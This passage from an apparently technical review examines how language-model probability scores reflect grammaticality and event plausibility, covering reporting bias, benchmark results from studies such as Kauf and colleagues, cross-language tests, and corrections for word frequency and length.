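The second prediction is that if two sentences have the same message, the difference in their log-probabilities should match the difference in how acceptable people find them. The researchers tested this on sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a textbook of Chinese syntax, after dropping the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. The two differences correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, as the framework predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. The researchers suggest that the Chinese pairs may not have varied enough, or that the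 model used to compare meanings was worse in Chinese.

The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not paired, because their messages then vary widely. The low separation scores described earlier fit this prediction.

### From messages to events

The paper applies its framework only to grammar, but the same formula has a consequence for plausibility that it does not draw. In a plausibility pair, both sentences are grammatical, so there is no error penalty and the messages are what differ. If the sentences also have the same form, then:

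log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

The difference between two probability scores therefore approximates the log ratio of the two message probabilities. In the invented scores for the nanny pair, the plausible sentence was about 27 times as probable as the swapped one. This would mean that people are about 27 times as likely to express the first message as the second, not that nannies tutor boys 27 times as often as boys tutor nannies.

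The ratio of message probabilities can be split into two parts. Let N be the number of times an event happens and r the average number of mentions for each occurrence. Then:

log [P(m₁) / P(m₂)] = log (N₁ / N₂) + log (r₁ / r₂)

The first term depends on how often an event happens, and the second depends on what people choose to write. Scores rank two events by how often they happen only if the difference in the second term doesn't cancel or outweigh the difference in the first.

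The sentences need the same form because, in this framework, wording is part of the message. "The boy was tutored by the nanny" describes the plausible event in the passive, which is less common than the active. Comparing it with "The boy tutored the nanny" would mix the plausibility of the events with the preference for active sentences.

The ratio of event frequencies is undefined for impossible events. A laptop has never bought a teacher, for example, so N is zero. Any probability that "The laptop bought the teacher" gets must come from fiction, jokes, linguists' examples and slips by people who meant "The teacher bought the laptop". The slips limit how low the probability can go. Suppose that people mean the plausible message a million times as often as the impossible one, but that one in 10,000 writers who mean the plausible message swaps the nouns by accident. The plausible sentence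 would then be only about 10,000 times as probable as the other. It would still be more probable, because slips add only a small fraction of its message's probability to the other sentence.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is people's tendency to write about the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme measured it by comparing real-world frequencies with counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. The clearest example is traffic accidents in the United States in 2006. The last column of the table gives the number of mentions per crash.

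| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because web pages also mention crashes in other years and countries, but this can't explain such large differences. Motorcycle crashes were about 1,200 times as common as plane crashes, which adds 7.1 to the log ratio of motorcycle to plane mentions. Each plane crash got about 2,700 times as many mentions, which subtracts 7.9. The total is −0.8, so plane crashes were mentioned 2.2 times as often. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give "The plane crashed" a higher probability than "The motorcycle crashed", and a tester who took this as a measure of how common the events are would wrongly conclude that plane crashes are more common.

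Reporting bias doesn't always reverse which of two events appears more common. Car crashes were about 52,000 times as common as plane crashes but got only 2.9 times as many mentions, so a comparison would rank them correctly but greatly understate the difference. Since accuracy on pairs depends only on the ranking, it is less vulnerable to reporting bias than any estimate of event probabilities from the scores.

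Other counts show the same pattern, with "murdered" appearing about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that people rarely write about breathing because it is usually too obvious to be worth communicating. This habit fits the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxim that people should say as much as the listener needs and no more.

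According to Gordon and Van Durme, people also report what they value, even when it is unsurprising, and ignore unusual facts that don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. People write "won the academy award" more than three times as often as "nominated for the academy award", although there are more nominees than winners. This kind of bias may help models on DTFit, where "The actor won the award" is the typical sentence partly because people hear more about wins.

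For swapped pairs, reporting bias should matter most when the implausible event is possible. A person biting a dog is more newsworthy than a dog biting a person. An event that never happens can't become news, so "The laptop bought the teacher" is unlikely to gain much probability from its novelty.

### Do models correct for reporting bias?

A model could learn more than the raw counts suggest, because writers reveal what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed extracting common knowledge from sentences like these.

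Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are better than text counts at estimating how often people do things. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the probabilities of different actions with published statistics. The models gave some probability to every action, including those missing from the counts, and estimated some common ones, such as blinking and eating, more accurately. But they did worse on breathing and thinking, and exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. Overall, the counts were closer to reality than any of the models. The models' errors also depended on their training text. BERT, trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, overestimated dying, while RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated being murdered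 or arrested.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar effect for the colours of objects. The models' predictions matched the text better than they matched people's perception of colour, and on average they amplified the reporting bias by 5 to 6%.

These are old models, and the more recent evidence is less direct. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) found that more common racial groups tended to get more mentions in a news corpus of 20 billion words, but not in proportion to their size. "Black" came before "woman" more than three times as often as "white" did. The researchers then inserted descriptions such as "bisexual" or "trans" into sentences like "I was talking to a woman" and scored them with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, models from 2023 and 2024. All three gave such descriptions higher probability in sentences about women than in sentences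 about men. The researchers interpret this as reporting bias that mirrors human text.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) accepts that models that process both images and text can cope with some reporting bias. "Yellow banana" may be rare in captions, but "yellow" and "banana" are both common, and yellow looks much the same on any object. Words about time are harder because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Only 0.2% of the training captions are relevant to this kind of reasoning, and adding more captions of the same kind would not change that percentage.

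The two studies suggest that reporting bias persisted as training data grew. Neither compares sentences about events, so they don't show how often the largest models of 2026 would still get a pair like the motorcycle and the plane wrong.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to reading event probabilities from token probabilities at all. They use the example of a biased coin that lands on heads more often than tails. A base model's probability of "heads" reflects how often people write the word, and models tend to favour "heads" even when the prompt says the coin is fair. A model trained to give correct answers should put all its probability on "heads", because that is always the best single guess. Neither probability is the coin's actual chance of landing on heads, so they recommend having models state probabilities explicitly instead.

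Their argument applies most strongly to the scores' numerical values, since the scores can rank sentences correctly even when the values are wrong. It also raises a problem for instruction-tuned models. The framework assumes that a model has learned how probable sentences are in ordinary text, but instruction tuning trains the model to give good responses instead. So the difference between two scores from such a model is a less direct estimate of message probabilities than the difference from a base model.

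### The dispute over thresholds

People can say that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a grammatical counterpart. Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued in 2024 that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cutoff should likewise separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* replies that the framework predicts an overlap between the probabilities of the two groups. As the moon example shows, a grammatical sentence with an improbable message can score below an ungrammatical one with a probable message. The lack of a cutoff therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to learn grammar.

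Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, then ran a test that this reply doesn't directly answer, because it uses pairs. They started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the last two words in four ways:

| Ending | Type of change |
|---|---|
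| cold beer | a less frequent phrase |
| water cold | ungrammatical |
| cold tears | odd but possible |
| cold laptops | meaningless as a drink |

Leivada and colleagues scored the sentences with eight open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and measured how much each change lowered the log-probability. They expected the ungrammatical ending, "water cold", to cause the largest drop. In all eight models, "cold laptops" caused a larger drop than "water cold". Seven models showed no significant difference between "cold tears" and "water cold", and in the eighth "cold tears" caused the larger drop. They conclude that the cause of a low probability can't be inferred from the probability alone. They compare this to seeing a diner grimace and inferring that the dish has too much salt, when too much oregano would cause the same expression.

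The message framework can accommodate this result. "Water cold" keeps the message and adds one error, while "cold laptops" keeps the grammar and replaces the message with a far less probable one. The formula doesn't require the error to lower the probability more than the change of message does. Both sides therefore agree that a sentence's probability mixes grammar and meaning, but they disagree about what matched pairs can show. Leivada and colleagues say that testing only grammatical violations guarantees that low scores will coincide with bad grammar. But controlled experiments are informative because they limit the possible causes. The result is a good reason not to infer the cause of a single low score, but a weaker reason to reject matched pairs.

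The experiment also tested only one grammatical violation, the reversal of an adjective and a noun. Leivada and colleagues note that this order is normal in Spanish and other languages the models may have been trained on, which could have reduced the penalty.

In every model, the scores fell sharply when a sentence's meaning became odd but its grammar stayed intact. Testers can use this sensitivity to measure plausibility, provided that both sentences in a pair are equally grammatical. Otherwise, a grammatical error in one sentence could look like implausibility.

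A probability cutoff can't separate plausible sentences from implausible ones either. A plausible sentence about an obscure subject can have a lower probability than an implausible one about a common subject. Any cutoff will also exclude some plausible sentences, for the reason Marvin and Linzen gave for grammatical ones. We can rank the two nanny sentences by probability, but we can't tell whether either one is plausible from its probability alone.

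People can judge how plausible a sentence is without comparing it to another, which makes the comparison between models and people uneven. Kauf and colleagues divided the EventsAdapt sentences into 32 lists, each with only one version of any item, so most raters judged a sentence without seeing its counterpart. The raters placed each sentence on a scale whose ends had a fixed meaning, while a model is scored on whether it ranks two sentences correctly.

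## What probability comparisons show models have learned about events

Language models almost always give a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one, but they are much less reliable when both events are possible and one is merely unlikely. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2023 journal version of Kauf and colleagues' event-knowledge study, which covers 1,215 sentence pairs. These include 391 EventsAdapt items, each counted once in the active and once in the passive, along with 395 DTFit pairs and 38 pairs from a neuroimaging study. In the 38 pairs, two living participants swap roles, as in "The cop is arresting the criminal" and "The criminal is arresting the cop".

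The five models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest, MPT, has 30 billion parameters. The researchers used summed log-probabilities for GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, and the repaired pseudo-log-likelihood for the masked models, BERT and RoBERTa. All five are base models because the researchers wanted to know how much word prediction alone can teach a model about events.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

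The table shows how often the plausible sentence in a pair got the higher score. All the EventsAdapt figures are for active sentences.

| | Impossible events (EventsAdapt, 128 pairs) | Unlikely events (EventsAdapt, 129 pairs) | Less typical events (DTFit, 395 pairs) | Unlikely events (extra set, 38 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| MPT (2023) | 97% | 84% | 93% | 89% |
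| GPT-J (2021) | 93% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 98% | 78% | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 74% | 88% | 84% |
| BERT (2018) | 95% | 77% | 86% | 89% |

On average, the models got 96% of the impossible pairs and 78% of the unlikely EventsAdapt pairs right, both far better than chance. The filter on raters helps explain the perfect human score on the impossible pairs, but the models' drop in accuracy doesn't depend on it.

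The drop may occur because the impossible sentences break a rule about the verb. Buying requires a buyer that can act, and a laptop can't. Linguists call this requirement a selectional restriction. A model could learn that things like laptops don't come before "bought" without learning much about what teachers and laptops do. The unlikely sentences break no such rule, since nannies and boys can both tutor.

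DTFit helps test this because its events, like the impossible ones, involve a person and a thing. If that mix of participants made the impossible pairs easy, DTFit should be just as easy, but accuracy on it was 89%. Rare words can't explain the lower score, because the words in DTFit are more common on average than those in the impossible pairs.

The 38 extra pairs help test whether models do worse on the unlikely EventsAdapt pairs simply because those pairs are less clear-cut. People's ratings separated the extra pairs by 0.76 on average, almost the same as the 0.78 for the impossible pairs, yet the models averaged only 85% accuracy on the extra pairs. The set is too small to be conclusive, since a single pair changes a model's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

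Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias contributes to the gap because it raises the probability of unlikely events but not of impossible ones. They did not test this explanation, and it is hard to test without knowing how often nannies and boys appear in each role in the training text.

### Older models and smaller models

Four simpler models served as baselines. TinyLSTM is a small next-word predictor trained on a million words. Another baseline measures how strongly each noun is associated with the verb as its subject or object. A thematic-fit model compares the object with an average of the words most associated with the subject and verb. The Structured Distributional Model adds a network of typical event participants extracted from a large collection of parsed text.

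These baselines chose the possible event in 66% to 90% of the impossible pairs, and the Structured Distributional Model did best. On the unlikely EventsAdapt pairs, three of the four performed at chance and the thematic-fit model reached 62%. Counting which words go together is therefore often enough to reject an impossible event, such as a laptop buying something, but it gives little information about who usually tutors whom. The large models learned more than this, but the comparison can't show whether their advantage comes from their design or from their training text, which was typically much larger.

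Model size mattered mainly for unlikely events. In an extended set of seven left-to-right models, even the smallest, DistilGPT-2, did well on the impossible pairs, while accuracy on the unlikely pairs rose steadily with size but was still below the human level at 30 billion parameters. This trend suggests that larger models would do better, but it doesn't show where the improvement would stop. The same gap appeared in the seven-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT that Kauf and colleagues scored in 2024.

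### Passives and synonyms

A model that has learned about an event should rank it the same way regardless of wording. Kauf and colleagues tested this by correlating the scores of differently worded sentences. The correlation between active and passive versions, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher", was 0.96 for human ratings and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the models. When near-synonyms replaced the original words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", the correlation was 0.90 for human ratings but 0.27 for BERT and 0.56 for the best models, MPT and RoBERTa.

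The correlations between scores for active sentences and their passives are weaker evidence than they look. The two versions share their nouns and verb, so their scores would correlate even if a model ignored who did what. BERT's scores for the plausible and swapped versions of the unlikely sentences correlated at 0.95, which is at least as high as its correlation between actives and passives. Most models were about as accurate on the passive pairs as on the active ones, which is better evidence because it shows they weren't relying only on the order of the nouns.

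The low correlations for synonyms could partly reflect word frequency. "Instructor" and "purchased" are rarer than "teacher" and "bought", so the scores would differ even if the model treated the events identically. A more direct test would check whether a model that ranks the teacher above the laptop as a buyer also ranks the instructor above the computer. The correlations show that wording strongly affects the scores, but they don't show whether it changes the rankings.

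### How much of a score comes from plausibility

Most of a sentence's score comes from its words. Kauf and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average difference between plausible and implausible sentences. When the implausible event was impossible, the difference was 0.78 for people and 0.19 for the models. When it was only unlikely, the difference was 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models.

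The two sentences in a swapped pair have the same words and the same length. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.57 (RoBERTa, impossible events) to 0.95 (BERT, unlikely events). Squaring these correlations shows that, in these two cases, one sentence's score predicts about a third of the variation in the other's for RoBERTa and about 90% for BERT. Human ratings of the two versions had a weak negative correlation for impossible events and no significant correlation for unlikely ones.

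In a regression, implausibility lowered the scores in all five models, but every model's scores also depended on at least three surface features, such as sentence length, active or passive voice, and noun frequency. None of these features had an overall effect on human ratings. This explains why the raw scores followed human ratings only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.59 for the impossible pairs and 0.17 for the unlikely ones. It doesn't undermine the accuracy figures for swapped pairs, because the two sentences in each pair use the same words, whose effects cancel out.

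### Errors that match human disagreement

The models tended to fail on the pairs that people also found difficult. More of the five models chose correctly when people's ratings of the two sentences were further apart, although the correlation was only moderate. Kauf and colleagues list 19 EventsAdapt pairs that at most two models got right, and 18 of those pairs have two living participants.

In four of the 19, people's average ratings also went against the intended answer. For instance, people rated "The dentist assisted the orderly" slightly more plausible than "The orderly assisted the dentist", the dataset's plausible version. It would be odd to count such a case as a failure of event knowledge. Other errors involve rare words, such as "milliner" and "tobacconist", or unusual spelling, such as "tour-guide".

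But people's ratings clearly supported the intended answer in 13 of the 19. The largest gap in ratings, 0.61, was between "The principal scolded the child" and the child scolding the principal, yet three of the five models still gave the second the higher score. Ambiguous items therefore explain only some of the models' errors on unlikely events.

### Plausibility in context

Kauf and colleagues (2024) also tested whether a context sentence could make an odd event plausible, using 100 items from an earlier experiment with people. In one item, the test sentence is "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." It is paired with either a sentence about the girl dressing up as a canary for Halloween or the sentence "Anna was definitely a very cute child." A control version replaces the girl with a bird.

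The researchers defined three measures, each of which counts how many items satisfy an inequality:

- General plausibility: P(bird sentence) > P(girl sentence)
- Context-dependent plausibility: P(girl sentence | canary costume) > P(girl sentence)
- Context sensitivity: P(girl sentence | canary costume) > P(girl sentence | cute child)

They calculated each measure twice, once from the probability of the critical word ("beak") and once from the probability of the whole test sentence. The ranges below cover the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all from 2023.

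| Measure | Critical word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| General plausibility | 0.90–0.98 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Context-dependent plausibility | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Context sensitivity | 0.90–0.99 | 0.76–0.84 |

The two ways of scoring differ clearly only on context sensitivity, which is also the most demanding measure. A model can satisfy the second inequality just because any sentence about a girl makes "The girl" a more likely opening for the next one. The third inequality compares two contexts, so mentioning the costume has to raise the next sentence's probability more than an irrelevant sentence about a child does.

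The whole-sentence score does worse because the words after "beak" dilute its effect on the score. Once the model has processed "beak", "and a bright yellow tail" is easier to predict whether or not anyone mentioned a costume. Kauf and colleagues found that the later words sometimes even got a higher probability after the irrelevant context than after the costume context.

This can reverse the result. Suppose the log-probability of "beak" is −6 after the costume and −10 after the cute child, a difference of 4 in the right direction. If the total log-probability of the words before "beak" is 2 higher with the cute child, and that of the words after it is 2.5 higher, the whole sentence scores 0.5 higher with the wrong context. The model then fails the item on the sentence score, even though it correctly gave "beak" a higher probability after the costume.

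Scoring one word is safe here because the word is the same in both contexts, so its frequency cancels out. However, the high scores may not come entirely from understanding the event. The costume sentence contains "canary", which is associated with "beak", and the sentence about Anna has no such word. A model that tracked only semantic relatedness, meaning how closely a word is associated with the topic of its context, could pass many of these items without working out that the girl is wearing the beak.

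In the original experiment, people decided whether the test sentence made sense to them, or whether it would make sense to someone who hadn't seen the context. The models' log-probabilities for the critical word, "beak", with and without the context also followed the same pattern as these judgments across the conditions.

### From improbable to inconceivable

The results so far mostly come from comparing a plausible event with an implausible one. Hu and colleagues tested whether probabilities also separate their categories of event, from probable to inconceivable. Each of their 70 items has one opening and several endings. In an item about chilling a drink, the probable ending is "ice", the improbable one "snow", the impossible one "fire" and the inconceivable one "yesterday". Hu and colleagues also gave the models an ungrammatical ending, such as "onto", for comparison.

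As a check on the categories, 149 people sorted the events into them. Their choices matched the researchers' labels for 96% of the probable events and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but for only 55% of the improbable and 63% of the impossible. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For instance, people called 36% of the improbable events probable. The labels in the middle of the scale are therefore debatable, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

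The researchers then scored the endings with three sizes of GPT-2 from 2019 and two sizes of Llama 3 from 2024, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each ending, including a full stop. In every model, the average fell from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable, and was lowest for the ungrammatical endings. The difference between each category and the next remained after they controlled for how often the endings appear in text. The inconceivable endings were more common phrases than the others, which should have raised their probability.

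A baseline that counts phrases in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four kinds of event, distinguishing only the ungrammatical endings from the inconceivable ones. So phrase frequency alone doesn't explain the neural models' success. The models' scores also predicted people's ratings of how likely the events were, but people rated nearly all impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, while the models' scores for them varied widely.

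These results look better than those of Kauf and colleagues, whose models had trouble with unlikely events. Hu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own items depend on physics, while Kauf and colleagues' items often depend on social roles. It is easier to imagine a situation in which a boy tutors a nanny than one in which someone chills a drink with snow. The statistics may also contribute, because a model can get many individual pairs wrong even when the average scores of two categories differ clearly. A reliable difference between categories is therefore a weaker result than high accuracy on pairs. However, Hu and colleagues' pairwise comparisons did mostly follow the expected order.

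Hu and colleagues also followed the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through ten stages of training, from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The model first separated ungrammatical endings from the others. It distinguished improbable from impossible events last, after it had separated probable from improbable and impossible from inconceivable. Young children also tend to call improbable events impossible. The researchers note the resemblance but don't claim that models develop as children do.

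The distinction learned last requires knowing what can happen, not just what usually happens. Snow and fire are both unusual ways to chill a drink, so a model that has learned only what is typical has little reason to rank one above the other. The evidence for this order comes from a single model from 2024, although *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same distinction also appeared last in the internal states of a newer version, OLMo 2.

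### Which results hold for newer models

The gap between impossible and unlikely events also appears in models from 2024. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) scored 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on 154 sets of English sentences. In one set, the cure for a disease is discovered by the doctor (typical), the guest (unlikely) or the stamp (impossible). The models were worse at ranking the typical event above an unlikely one than above an impossible one.

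The models also had more trouble when neither event was typical. Ranking the guest above the stamp was harder than ranking the doctor above it, which fits with this distinction appearing late in OLMo's training. When the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible one wasn't, as with "medication" and "guest", all the models performed at or below chance.

Lepori and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families on sentences from several studies, including those of Kauf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. In models with at least two billion parameters, a measure based on internal states separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better.

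They also fitted a statistical model that used Gemma 2's sentence probabilities to predict how many people would call an event possible. For someone staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the predictions were 59%, 63% and 60%, while the actual proportions were 100%, 53% and 5%. These are selected examples, but they show how little a sentence's probability can reveal about an event without a matched sentence for comparison.

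The detailed results on passives and synonyms, and the finding that scoring the critical word works better than scoring the whole sentence, still come only from tests of models from 2023 or earlier. None of the later studies described here repeated those tests.

### Turkish relative clauses

The best evidence against a general ability to use event knowledge comes from Turkish. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) used sentences like "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong." In Turkish, as in English, either person could have run away, but the model is the more plausible one because fashion models are more likely than bodyguards to flee from reporters.

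The study had 40 such sentences, and both readings were possible in all of them. In half, plausibility favoured the noun that the Turkish sentence mentions first (the model in this example), and in the other half it favoured the second noun (the bodyguard). Turkish speakers read each sentence and answered a question about who had done the action, and 86 remained after Karakaş excluded those who answered unusually quickly or slowly. For the language models, Karakaş wrote two short continuations of each sentence, one for each reading, and compared their average log-probability per token.

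| | Chose the second noun when plausibility favoured the first | Chose the second noun when plausibility favoured the second | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Turkish version of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 90% | 70% | −20 |

Plausibility changed people's answers substantially but had little or no consistent effect on the models. The samples are small, though, and Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only 20 of the sentences, so its shift of −20 points comes from two sentences out of ten. None of the three models showed a statistically significant shift. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 30 points either way, which still rules out a shift as large as people's for Turkish GPT-2 and Qwen3, but not for the DeepSeek model.

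Qwen3's scores, unlike its choices, showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. When plausibility favoured the first noun, the average advantage of the second noun's continuation was larger by 5.74 in log-probability per token, or a factor of about 300 for every token. Such a large effect seems unlikely to come from plausibility alone. The continuations contain different words, Turkish words often split into several tokens, and the per-token averages are sensitive to how they split. Karakaş also suggests that instruction tuning may make a model's probabilities too extreme.

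The test also doesn't isolate event knowledge. A language model may have learned that fashion models flee from reporters but fail to use this when interpreting an ambiguous sentence, which is how Karakaş interprets the results. Comparing "The model ran away from reporters" with "The bodyguard ran away from reporters" would help to show whether the language model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. If it ranked these simple sentences correctly and still chose the wrong reading of the ambiguous one, the problem would be in combining plausibility with grammar. The Turkish results therefore limit what success on simple pairs can show, but they don't contradict that success.

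### Other languages

Mandarin allows a closer comparison with the English pairs. Michaelov and colleagues used 57 sets of Mandarin sentences, including one in which a student either solves or restrains a maths problem. As in English, the models could generally distinguish typical events from impossible ones, and they had more difficulty when the possible event was unusual. This suggests that the results aren't limited to English, although Mandarin is also well represented in training text.

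The effect of swapping argument roles on surprisal may not be consistent across languages. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) reports that earlier work by Xu and colleagues found different surprisal trends in English, Mandarin and German. In Dutch, models appear to be sensitive to context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that a critical word had higher surprisal in incoherent passages than in coherent ones, both for models trained only on Dutch and for other large models.

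Translating an English test can introduce errors. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model with 125 million parameters that scored 34% on translated minimal pairs, well below chance. In some of the translated sets, the correct sentence consistently contained a rarer word than the incorrect one, and the model gave the more common word a higher probability. The same model scored about 50% on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, which is about what guessing would give. The model is small and was trained on only 100 million words, so its failures are weak evidence about larger models.

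*Global PIQA* (2025) avoids some of the translation problem because over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries wrote questions about everyday knowledge in their own languages. A separate set of translated questions allows direct comparisons between languages. The best models averaged more than 90% accuracy across languages, but on the translated questions even the best proprietary model had a gap of 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages. These results come from prompting, but the benchmark also has a version for base models that compares the probabilities of two possible answers. That version could be used to check whether probability scores vary as much between languages.

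## Word frequency, wording and related words as sources of error

A sentence is more probable under a model if it is short, uses common words or standard phrasing, or contains words that suit the topic. Any of these can make the less plausible sentence in a pair score higher than the more plausible one, even if the model has learned which event is more plausible. A tester can often prevent these errors because they depend on the words in the test sentences, but can do little about reporting bias, which comes from what people choose to write about.

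### Word frequency and sentence length

"The jeweller polished the opal" describes a more typical event than "The jeweller polished the car", but "car" is a much more common word. Suppose "opal" makes up one in 2 million words of ordinary text and "car" one in 5,000. Suppose a model gives "opal" a probability of 0.001 after "The jeweller polished the", and "car" 0.002. The sentence about the car is then twice as probable, even though the opening words make "opal" 2,000 times as probable as usual and "car" only 10 times. The model has learned the link between jewellers and opals, but the sentence scores don't show it because "car" is so common.

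A swapped pair largely avoids this problem because both sentences contain the same words, a control that a pair with a substituted word lacks. The control isn't exact, because a rare word may not be equally improbable at the start and the end of a sentence.

Michaelov and colleagues measured the effect of word frequency using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. Models ranked a pair correctly more often when the possible word was common, and less often when the impossible word was common. Both effects remained after they accounted for how typical the events were and how closely the words were related to the context. The test statistics for frequency (394 and 303) were larger than those for typicality and relatedness, which ranged from 127 to 198.

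Sentence length causes a similar error, since a plausible sentence can score lower than a less plausible one just because it is longer. The size of this error depends on the sentences being compared. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used models' log-probabilities to predict which of two sentences people would choose. Adjusting for length made less difference than in an earlier study by Lau and colleagues, possibly because the sentences in the earlier study differed much more in length.

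### How much to correct

SLOR, the usual correction, adjusts for frequency and length by fixed amounts. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether these are the right amounts. They used a more flexible formula:

score = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability, u is the summed log-frequency of its tokens, and ℓ is the number of tokens. SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0. A β below 1 means SLOR corrects too much for frequency. A positive γ means dividing by length favours long sentences too much.

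Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ separately for each model from people's ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, and tested the formula only on sentences they had not used to fit it. The models came from OPT and Pythia, two families of open base models from 2022 and 2023, and had up to 30 billion parameters. In every model, β was below 1 and γ was above 0, so SLOR overcorrected for both frequency and length.

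The fitted formula improved most on SLOR in the two largest Pythia models. Its correlation with people's ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than the raw log-probability's. These gains imply correlations of roughly 0.33 for the raw score, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for the fitted formula. Even the best correction fell well short of the 0.86 correlation between two random halves of the human raters. Most of the improvement came from γ, the length term.

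Larger models needed less correction for frequency. Tjuatja and colleagues attributed this to larger models using context better to predict rare words. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in general but much less surprising in a scientific article, and a model that uses this context depends less on overall frequency. With a β of 0.7, the formula would still rank the jeweller's opal above the car, but by 3.5 in log-probability instead of 5.3.

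*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that SLOR worked best for older models, while PenLP, which adjusts only for length, worked best for later ones. This fits the trend that Tjuatja and colleagues found. But they also found that every model needed a substantial frequency correction, so dropping that correction completely may go too far.

These results are about acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds. Tjuatja and colleagues deliberately used pairs of equally plausible sentences, so their values of β and γ may not suit a plausibility test. A tester would have to fit new values to plausibility ratings, which is more work than choosing pairs with matching words.

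### Several wordings of one answer

A tester can also score the possible answers to a question and pick the most probable one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, identified an error in this method. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings, so different wordings of the same answer have to share it, which is called surface form competition. In one example, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The right answer is "whirlpool bath", but the much more common wording "bathtub" takes up much of the probability even though it isn't one of the options.

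Changing the wording of an answer can change whether it scores higher than another answer. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. The model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides the probability of an answer by its usual probability in that kind of task:

score(y) = P(y | x, domain) / P(y | domain)

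Here y is the answer and x is the question. The domain is the kind of task, represented by a short neutral text. For a set of common-sense questions, this text was "? the answer is:", and for questions about causes it was "because". The table applies the formula to the North America question with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after the neutral text | Corrected score |
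|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.2 | 0.004 | 50 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 50 |
| Canada | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 |

The raw probability of "Canada" is 20 times that of "U.S. of A.", but the corrected scores rank both names for the United States above "Canada". The correction works perfectly here because the question multiplies the probability of both names by the same factor, 50. In a real model, the two factors may not be equal. The calculation resembles the one for the jeweller, which compared each word's probability after the opening with its usual frequency.

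Dividing by the probability of the answer alone, without the neutral text, worked poorly because the models' estimates varied widely. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to estimate the probability of a short phrase with nothing before it.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on model size. The table shows some results for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters).

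| Question set | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
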